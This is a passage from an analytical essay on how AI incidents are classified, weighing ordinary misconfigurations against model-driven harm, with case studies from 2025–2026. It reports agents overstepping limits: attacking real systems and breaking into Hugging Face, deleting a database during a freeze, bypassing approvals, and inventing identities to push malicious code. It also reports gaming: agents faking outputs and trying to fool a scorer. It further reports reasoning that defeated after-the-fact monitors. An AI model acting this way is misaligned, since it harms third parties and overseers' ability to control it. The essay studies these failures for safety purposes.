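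Hoffmann concluded that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, whereas MIT classifies about half as intentional. Both could be right, because Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional in borderline cases unless there was evidence otherwise, and MIT's collection is larger and probably more recent, which would have given deepfake incidents more time to accumulate.

### The share of ordinary failures

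Only one of these analyses has a category close to "wrong setting". Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) say they sorted more than 1,200 incidents by hand into 29 groups of technical vulnerability for *CORTEX*, their proposed method for scoring AI risks. They put 76 incidents under "infrastructure and lifecycle", of which 25 involved a wrongly configured endpoint (a point where other software connects to the system), 12 a lack of monitoring or audit trails, and 13 a system that drifted after deployment. The other 26 involved attacks or hostile use, so they don't belong in a count of ordinary failures. Another 19 incidents, listed under security, involved insecure interfaces, which often result from careless setup.

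The counts for the 29 groups add up to only 624, although each of the 1,200 incidents was supposed to go into one group. Muhammad and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the table shows each group's share of both totals.

| What counts as ordinary | Incidents | Share of 624 | Share of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration only | 25 | 4% | 2% |
| Also poor monitoring and drift | 50 | 8% | 4% |
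| Also insecure interfaces | 69 | 11% | 6% |

The share therefore lies somewhere between 2% and 11%, but even that range is doubtful. The same table has only 25 incidents of deepfakes and other synthetic media, which is hard to reconcile with MIT's finding that deepfake video is the most common purpose. None of its 29 groups covers outages, so a coder might have put the ambulance service's failure under configuration or left it out.

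*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find AI incidents in news articles and group them into 54,386 clusters, each meant to represent one event. The most common label, at 19.78%, was "lack of capability or robustness". This label covers systems that weren't good enough for their job and perhaps some that broke down, but *RiskNet* doesn't separate the two. Readers can't compute the share of ordinary failures from *RiskNet* or from the figures published by MIT and CSET.

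Even if every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) were coded perfectly, the data would show each cause's share only among incidents that reached the database. The Texas City and Atomic Energy Commission records at least came from organisations that had to keep them.

### Biases of the records

Most of the AIID's evidence comes from journalists, who have little reason to cover common or dull failures. Hoffmann thinks the database overrepresents attention-grabbing incidents and those connected with current debates. Journalists cover deepfakes of politicians, for example, but they usually don't report that an AI assistant stopped working for an afternoon unless it has millions of users.

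Companies see many more ordinary failures than news stories cover. Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, studied incidents at cloud services for generative AI and found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of them. So companies have logs of faults that their customers and engineers notice. These logs would be much better for counting outages than a collection of news stories, but they are generally private.

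Submission to the AIID is voluntary. Its editors thanked 96 named contributors in 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, so the interests of a fairly small group could affect which incidents were recorded. The editors accept that some causes cannot be known, because a log may no longer exist or nobody can establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

All this doesn't necessarily make ordinary failures look too rare compared with the main hazard, because journalists may be just as unlikely to hear about a model that exceeds its instructions inside a developer's test network. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm. A lower bound helps establish whether a harm exists, but lower bounds on two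 harms don't determine the ratio between them.

### Errors by language models

Language models can classify thousands of incidents, but their mistakes, like those of human coders, distort the counts for rare categories most. MIT says its classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. In tests, the model that Zhang and colleagues used for their full dataset classified intent correctly 78% of the time.

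If a classifier with that accuracy makes mistakes at the same rate in both directions, it will report about half of incidents as intentional when half are. For a category with a true share of 4%, it will report about 24%. MIT's figure of one half could therefore be about right even if the classifier is often wrong, but the figure for a small category, such as wrong settings, could be far off.

High accuracy can also be misleading. The same model got the timing of incidents right 94% of the time. But by MIT's figures, about 98% of incidents happened after deployment, so a program that always answered "after deployment" would score higher without ever identifying a failure that happened before deployment.

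Using several models helps show which cases are doubtful. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to independently sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or mark them as out of scope. Incidents on which the models didn't agree went into a separate tier for ambiguous cases, which a person could then review.

### Repeated failures

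An AI system can repeat the same mistake on thousands of people, and editors have to decide whether that is one incident or thousands. The AIID has separate entries for at least eleven wrongful arrests after false face matches, but a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against so many families that the government resigned.

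The AIID's editors have proposed *variants* to keep the database from filling with repeated incidents. A variant has the same causes and AI systems as an incident already in the database, and similar harms, so an editor can attach it to the existing entry.

Such a rule is likely to undercount outages. If the ambulance service's supplier had 40 customers and the certificate failed for all of them, the editors might well record one incident with one cause, whereas 40 scammers who each made a deepfake of a different celebrity could account for 40 entries.

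Software that groups news stories by incident can miscount the incidents. On a test set of 351 real incidents, the method Zhang and colleagues used produced 476 clusters, 36% too many. They chose a strict grouping rule because a looser one had merged more than 260,000 reports into a single cluster.

### Which incidents the law makes reportable

Mandatory reports could eventually fill some of these gaps, since the company involved usually knows more than a journalist does. But laws differ widely in which incidents companies must report.

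Under the EU's AI Act, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition applies regardless of cause and excludes near misses.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of *frontier models*, the largest and most capable ones. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a *critical safety incident*, which has four branches:

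- somebody gains access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

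This law defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth branch is unusual because it can require a report before anyone is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act originally tied reportable incidents to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The final version adopts California's definition.

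| Law | Deadline for a report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Set separately from California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

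*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the two postponed European dates, the first for systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use and the second for AI in regulated products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate European duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The date for New York comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

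The outage would be a serious incident in the EU because a patient died and the Act covers deaths caused indirectly. Systems that rank emergency calls are on the high-risk list, so the supplier would have to report the outage within 10 days, but only once the postponed duties apply. A lawyer might object that the certificate failed rather than the AI system, though "incident or malfunctioning" seems broad enough to include both. Neither California nor New York would require a report, even if the system ran on a frontier model, because nobody accessed or altered the weights without authorization, the model was never out of control, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold.

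The agent case is less clear in Europe. A tool for tidying servers probably isn't on the high-risk list, so any report would have to come from the model's developer under the separate duty. That would depend on whether €300,000 of damage is "serious harm to property", and the Act gives no figure for this. In California, the developer wouldn't have to report the incident. The agent broke its instructions and used a password without permission, but nobody died or got hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The same will be true in New York.

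If the agent also altered its activity log so that the developer's monitoring missed the deletion, the fourth branch of California's definition might apply, even though the damage is the same. The developer would still have to decide whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and could reasonably argue that one deleted database didn't. If the agent had misled only the software firm, not the developer, that branch wouldn't apply.

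## What caused the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Public databases rarely record what went wrong first in an AI incident, but the companies involved or outside investigators have published detailed accounts of a few recent cases. An analyst can classify these cases by hand by asking, as with the tanker crash, what started the incident and what did the harm.

The table below does this for 12 entries. Claude is Anthropic's family of models, Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Irregular is a firm that runs security tests for AI developers. A question mark means the code is doubtful. None of the codes is official.

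| Incident | What started it | What did the harm | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's offensive posts, July 2025 | A faulty update to the bot's instructions | The text of the posts (?) | Ordinary throughout (?) |
| Replit's agent deletes a customer's database, July 2025 | The agent ignores a freeze on changes (?) | The agent's deletion | Hazard throughout (?) |
| Claude gives worse answers, August–September 2025 | Infrastructure bugs | Poor service | Ordinary throughout |
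| Amazon's agent causes an outage in China, 2025 | Overly broad permissions | The agent's changes (?) | Escalation (?) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems, January 2026 | Internet access left on by mistake | The agent's attack | Escalation |
| Anthropic exposes internal files, March 2026 | A wrong setting | The exposure | Ordinary throughout |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company, 2026 | Internet access left on by mistake | The agent's attack | Escalation |
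| Claude Mythos 5 publishes malicious software, 2026 | Internet access left on by mistake | The agent's attack | Escalation |
| An unreleased Claude model breaks into a company, 2026 | Internet access left on by mistake | The agent's attack | Escalation |
| Meta's and Google's models in Irregular's tests | Internet access left on by mistake | The agents' attacks (?) | Escalation (?) |
| UK government tests, July 2026 | The agents' own actions (?) | The agents' actions | Hazard throughout (?) |
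| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Impossible tasks and failed isolation (?) | The agents' attack | Escalation (?) |

No deaths were reported, so "harm" here mostly means stolen data, deleted records, lost service and offensive text. Under this coding, an ordinary failure started ten of the twelve incidents, and an agent's own actions caused the harm in nine. People who want better test environments and people who want better-behaved models can therefore each cite a large majority of the incidents, as in the hypothetical record of 1,000 accidents.

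The totals don't show how common each kind of incident is, because dull incidents usually don't get the detailed reports that dramatic ones do. Five of the entries come from one firm's test environments. If those five count as one, there are eight incidents in total. An ordinary failure started six of the eight, and agents did the harm in five of the eight.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

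In each test, the model had to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environments. For one test, Irregular had also chosen a company name that matched a real but obscure web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to "human oversight", meaning a slip.

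These were ordinary failures, but the models' actions caused the harm. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched the target's. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it looked for others online and broke into one. The result of the milk test is fairly clear even for the attack on the company with the matching name, because Irregular had also given the models the target's address inside the test network. A conventional program would have tried that address and stopped.

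Anthropic nevertheless concluded in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how closely a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that the prompt had ruled out internet access, so the models arguably had good grounds for treating real systems as part of the exercise.

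In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It had relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and it now thought that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 given the same evidence without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

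Other parts of the July account changed too. The research model had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, which Anthropic had found cautiously encouraging. In most reruns it continued the attack, so the first stop may have been luck. Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it hadn't mentioned in July, and disclosed a fourth incident, found in records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

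Both readings are partly right, because the harm required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But when it recreated the problem in a simulated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The setting was the same, so the difference came from the models. The 30% figure may overstate how often the newer models would do this outside a simulation, since they acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

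Causes like these multiply, so dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and isolation fails in ten of them. A model that misuses the resulting internet access 80% of the time would do so eight times, and one that misuses it 30% of the time would do so three times. Making isolation failures ten times rarer would bring either figure below one. But many customers give their agents internet access on purpose, and isolation can't help there. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack and the released models have extra safeguards.

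Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a common cause failure, since the same biased reasoning contributed to the attack and defeated the check on it. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

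### Counting Irregular's cases

Meta and Google also had incidents in tests run by Irregular. Meta confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured a test of its Muse Spark model, according to EDRM (2026), a trade site for people who handle electronic evidence. Irregular maintains that all the disclosures that followed Anthropic's involve the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents".

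That is reasonable for counting test setup mistakes, much as forty leaks from one bad batch of gaskets might count as one fault. It is less reasonable for counting attacks, because Anthropic's part alone covers four incidents and seven runs, and its first three incidents each involved a different scenario.

Irregular also argues that the attack on the company with the matching name reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the company had weak security and most of the best models could have broken in. This is a fair point about the models' capabilities, but it doesn't explain why a few runs led to an attack on a real company when the vast majority stayed inside the test network. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

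### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the agents' behaviour. They report that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

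It is hard to say what started this. OpenAI's technical report and its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe several earlier events that might qualify:

- On 8 May an agent in training received a task that depended on files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get round its restrictions and failed.
- Later in May, other agents began leaving notes for one another and reached the internet. One internal team noticed some of this activity.
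- On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in a test. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff took the affected system offline and closed some of the gaps. Tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents stuck on difficult tasks got round the isolation again. The break-in followed from 11 to 13 July.

An investigator who goes back to May will find an ordinary mistake in writing a task, but one who follows Eurostat's rule and codes the last abnormal event before the harm will record that agents broke out. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, whereas in Anthropic's cases someone had simply left a connection open. "Escalation" seems the better code, since the impossible tasks and the decision to let the June test continue were both ordinary failures, but "hazard throughout" is also defensible.

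The sequence resembles the one at Texas City, where the refinery had overfilled the same tower many times before the explosion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

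OpenAI also found causes in the model. During one training run that contributed to the model, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common, and training then reinforced them. Agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues think many of the agents had been working on tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test.

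Ordinary safeguards could also have made a large difference. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The version OpenAI used by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT.

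That is a much bigger effect than the difference between 80% and 30% in Anthropic's simulation, but the two aren't comparable. The companies measured different behaviour in different models, and OpenAI designed its public set-up partly to restrain the model.

### Why the agents attacked

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face. OpenAI also called the attempt to look up solutions a "primary driver". Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers. In their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could pass these answers off as legitimate. OpenAI describes this motive too, so the accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

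The difference matters for prevention. Developers can hide answers better from agents that are looking for them, but agents trying to fool a scorer also have a reason to tamper with the logs that investigators use to work out what happened. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked outputs, though these were all small-scale tests, and they saw no successful change to the original transcripts. The effort was pointless anyway, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer.

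### Incidents with internet access switched on

The model's contribution is easier to isolate when nobody has left a connection open by mistake. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, carried out 122 runs with internet access deliberately on. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, or about 8% of them, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were alike. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the Institute's tests, and distinguishes these tests from the misconfigured ones because their internet access was intentional.

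This rate looks much higher than Irregular's figure of less than 1 in 10,000, but much of the gap may come from what each organisation counted. The Institute counted unsanctioned actions of any size, while Irregular's figure covers attacks on real systems. It is also unclear how many of Irregular's simulations had internet access.

The case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the model's release in September 2026 after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Nobody has attributed the failures to a wrong setting. But a failed test isn't an accident, and outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were without the details.

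*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025 in which agents damaged systems they had legitimate access to. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had done so without permission. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which suggests that the missing separation was an ordinary failure too.

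Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. A cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error and misconfigured access, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. This argument is in effect the milk test, and it is partly convincing. An ordinary script with the same access could have caused an outage, but only if somebody had written it to make those changes.

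Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents involving agents and concluded that what people can notice, stop or undo depends heavily on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model. The founder, for instance, learned of the deletion only after it was complete. A company can therefore limit the harm from a badly behaved agent by deploying it differently, without improving the agent itself.

### Failures without a dangerous agent

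Many AI failures would be familiar to any internet company. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes poor answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One sent requests to the wrong type of server and affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were complaining about.

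In March 2026 a misconfigured content system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, and five days later a routine update accidentally included source code (Shazhaev, 2026, *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week*). Classifying incidents by the label "misconfiguration" would put the file leak in the same category as the attack by Mythos 5, although no model contributed to the leak.

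Outages are probably the most frequent failures of this kind. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu et al., 2025) covered eight services from three providers and found that ChatGPT's failures took longer to fix than Claude's but happened less often. Studies like this can measure how often and for how long a service fails, but not how its users were affected, so they provide the frequency part of the two-part weight but not the harm part.

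Even the reported frequency is probably too low for failures that don't stop a service. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning nobody noticed them until an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and includes the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, which few people would call AI. But Anthropic's three bugs fit the pattern, as do the many cloud-service faults mentioned earlier that people, not automatic monitors, reported.

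Grok's offensive posts are harder to classify. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model and said the problem was independent of the underlying model. For 16 hours, Grok had operated under old instructions to match the tone of other users' posts and not to be afraid of offending people. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a similar case from that May, when a change to Grok's instructions made it bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

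xAI's explanation of the July posts is plausible, since they followed a change in the instructions and stopped after xAI removed it. But it doesn't show that the model made no difference. Giving the same instructions to several models would be a fairly cheap way to find out. If most of them praised Hitler, the instructions would be to blame, and if only Grok did, its training would be at least partly responsible.

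### What a company gains by calling it a misconfiguration

A misconfiguration sounds like something a company can fix within days. Irregular reported "no active issues" within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure. A fault in the model may require new training and delay a release, and it raises doubts about a product that customers already use.

A misconfiguration can also be someone else's fault. Meta attributed its case to its evaluator, although the agent that acted was Meta's. Anthropic was more careful and said it was approaching the fixes as if it were responsible. The "misconfiguration" label might also affect future reporting duties, though California's rule on loss of control wouldn't cover these cases because nobody was killed or injured.

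But companies can also benefit from blaming the model. A break-in by highly capable agents using unknown flaws sounds less embarrassing than one by agents that staff had noticed in June and allowed to continue. OpenAI (2026) first announced the Hugging Face case as a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August it was calling the agents' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" for the world. According to CyberScoop's coverage of OpenAI, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. IANS drew a less flattering lesson from the same report in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The case can accurately be described as a failure of security, alignment or incident response, but each description identifies a different failed barrier.

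Early accounts may also favour ordinary causes for the innocent reason that such causes are quicker to confirm. Anthropic found its first three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July. Investigators can easily confirm an open connection in that time, but explaining why a model used it took weeks of further experiments. Anthropic's reversal in September went against its commercial interest, which makes the later account more credible.

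Incident records can easily preserve a developer's first explanation after the developer has revised it. The AI-generated entry in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) codes the case as a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments, which was a fair summary of what Anthropic had said by then. Even after Anthropic's September reassessment, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". This is true, since the connection was already open, but a coder who relied on it could miss that Anthropic had changed its view.

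### What outside investigators could examine

The METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, independently checks only part of OpenAI's account. The investigators could study what the agents did and why. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

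People who are allowed to examine only the agents will mostly find causes in the agents. The evidence about the June alert and the missing monitors therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. These admissions are fairly believable because they are embarrassing, but OpenAI could have left others out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't judge how far the instructions contributed.

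OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their findings.

Anthropic has promised METR broader access for an inquiry into Anthropic's four incidents, including transcripts from outside the incident period and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. The inquiry was initially planned for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

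Two other METR publications from the autumn could be mistaken for the results of its inquiry into the hacking incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's report of 5 November is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the inquiry. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the incidents by that date, so the case that the models were partly to blame still rests largely on Anthropic's own experiments.

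## Whether AI risk assessment should give ordinary failures more weight

An engineer at an AI company who spends a month checking network settings can't spend that month studying why a model attacked somebody. Some researchers think AI safety work neglects ordinary failures, while others want it to stay focused on what very capable models might do. A middle view is that ordinary failures matter mainly because they remove the barriers around such models.

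### Systems that don't work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues, makes a well-known case for giving ordinary failures more weight. It argues that critics and regulators, like sellers, tend to assume that AI systems work, and then debate whether they are fair or dangerous. But many systems don't work. Some attempt the impossible, such as predicting criminality from a face, and others are badly built or can't do what the seller claims.

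Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a program that warned doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it against patient records at the University of Michigan's hospital reported in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. A hospital can find this kind of failure in its own records, without a theory of how powerful AI might behave.

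The CSET study in which Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm supports the same view. CSET concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and criticises policies that use computing power as a proxy for danger because they overlook weak systems that people design or use irresponsibly. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,705 media articles about AI incidents and argues that the weaknesses behind them often extend beyond the model to data, integration, daily operation and human oversight.

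None of this evidence accounts for how much each kind of system is used. Simple systems have made decisions about welfare, policing and hiring for years, affecting millions of people, while agents that can break into a company are new. The larger number of incidents with simple systems could therefore reflect more use rather than more danger per use. Hoffmann's study also came out before the break-ins of 2026. Still, a health regulator who wants to reduce harm this year should care about total harm, which can be large when hundreds of hospitals use a mediocre program.

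### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. If AI spreads as slowly, they argue, people will have time to find and fix its failures. They also expect that nobody will trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They think familiar engineering methods can help control it, such as giving each program only the access it needs and building in circuit breakers. They distrust numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophes, partly because nobody knows whether some of those risks are above zero.

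The 2026 break-ins are a problem for part of this argument. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. OpenAI had never entrusted the agents with those servers.

The evidence gives more support to the argument for familiar precautions. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, though a more persuasive agent might have succeeded. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) credits human judgement and standard good practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody's vigilance.

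### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks looking for the part that failed is often the wrong way to understand an accident. She helped investigate the Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine whose faulty software killed two patients in Texas. An earlier model had the same fault, but hardware interlocks kept it from overdosing anyone. The manufacturer left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. A record that gives the cause as "software error" is accurate but omits the decision to remove the interlocks.

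In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a control problem that involves managers and regulators as well as equipment. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has applied her ideas to AI. He criticises AI safety research for focusing on the technical properties of models and neglecting the organisations and people around them.

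This is a good argument against studying models in isolation, but it doesn't by itself justify giving ordinary failures more weight. Leveson's method starts with the losses people want to prevent and works back to the controls that would prevent them. An AI developer that followed it might well put most of its effort into controlling its most capable model.

Leveson would probably also object to the two-part formula. She distrusts multiplying probabilities along a chain of events, because one management decision can make every event in the chain more likely. An assessor can partly answer this objection by including shared causes in *p*, though the effect of a manager's decision to rush a test is hard to quantify.

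### Losses with no precedent

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity can't manage threats to its survival by trial and error, because it would have no chance to learn from the error. The managers of the American nuclear programme had taken a similar view of radiation. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), warned that companies were racing to build autonomous systems while safety research lagged behind, and that people could irreversibly lose control of them. If they are right, the worst loss could exceed all the losses in the incident databases combined.

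People who hold this view also argue that past counts reveal little about more capable models, since earlier ones couldn't have done the same harm. AISI, for example, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when testing earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Anthropic's pre-release checks didn't reveal misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's, because the company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

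Critics can fairly reply that if the record can't show that the next model is safe, it can't show that the model is dangerous either. Newer models also don't always behave worse. In Anthropic's reconstruction, its newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. But a more capable model could do more damage when it misbehaves, so a lower *p* doesn't guarantee a lower weight. It seems reasonable to act on weaker evidence when nobody could recover from the loss than when the loss would only be expensive, because better evidence might not come until the loss has happened.

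### Ordinary failures as missing barriers

The two camps disagree less if ordinary failures are dangerous mainly because they let capable models get out of their environments. Anthropic concedes that in the incidents it disclosed in July, it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In both companies' cases, the wrong setting mattered because of how the model used it.

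Ordinary failures may also make the model more dangerous. Developers train models on practice tasks and reward success. If a task is broken and only cheating earns the reward, the training teaches the model to cheat. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The problems included broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

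Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what such defects can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model without this training did nothing as bad. A real training run has a much smaller proportion of flawed tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure their normal effect, and Anthropic doesn't think flawed tasks are the only cause of misbehaviour. But the experiment suggests that a careless mistake in a training task can raise *p* for every later failure, as a wrongly assembled relief valve does.

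The main hazard can arise without an ordinary failure. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In some of its runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent went beyond its task despite having the instructions it needed. A criminal may also be able to use a model to write malicious software without any lapse by the developer.

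### What ten runs out of 122 imply

AISI's rate of about 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4.5% to 14%, is the closest thing to a public estimate of how often an agent misuses an open connection.

If a developer carries out 100,000 test runs a year and mistakenly leaves internet access open in one of every 1,000, 100 runs would be misconfigured. At AISI's rate, an agent would take an unsanctioned action in about eight of them, with a 95% range of about 4.5 to 14.

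However, an unsanctioned action is not a catastrophe, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 in its tests. The calculation therefore also needs *s*, the chance that a run with an unsanctioned action ends in a serious breach. None of the ten such runs did, but with so few runs, *s* could still be as high as about 26%.

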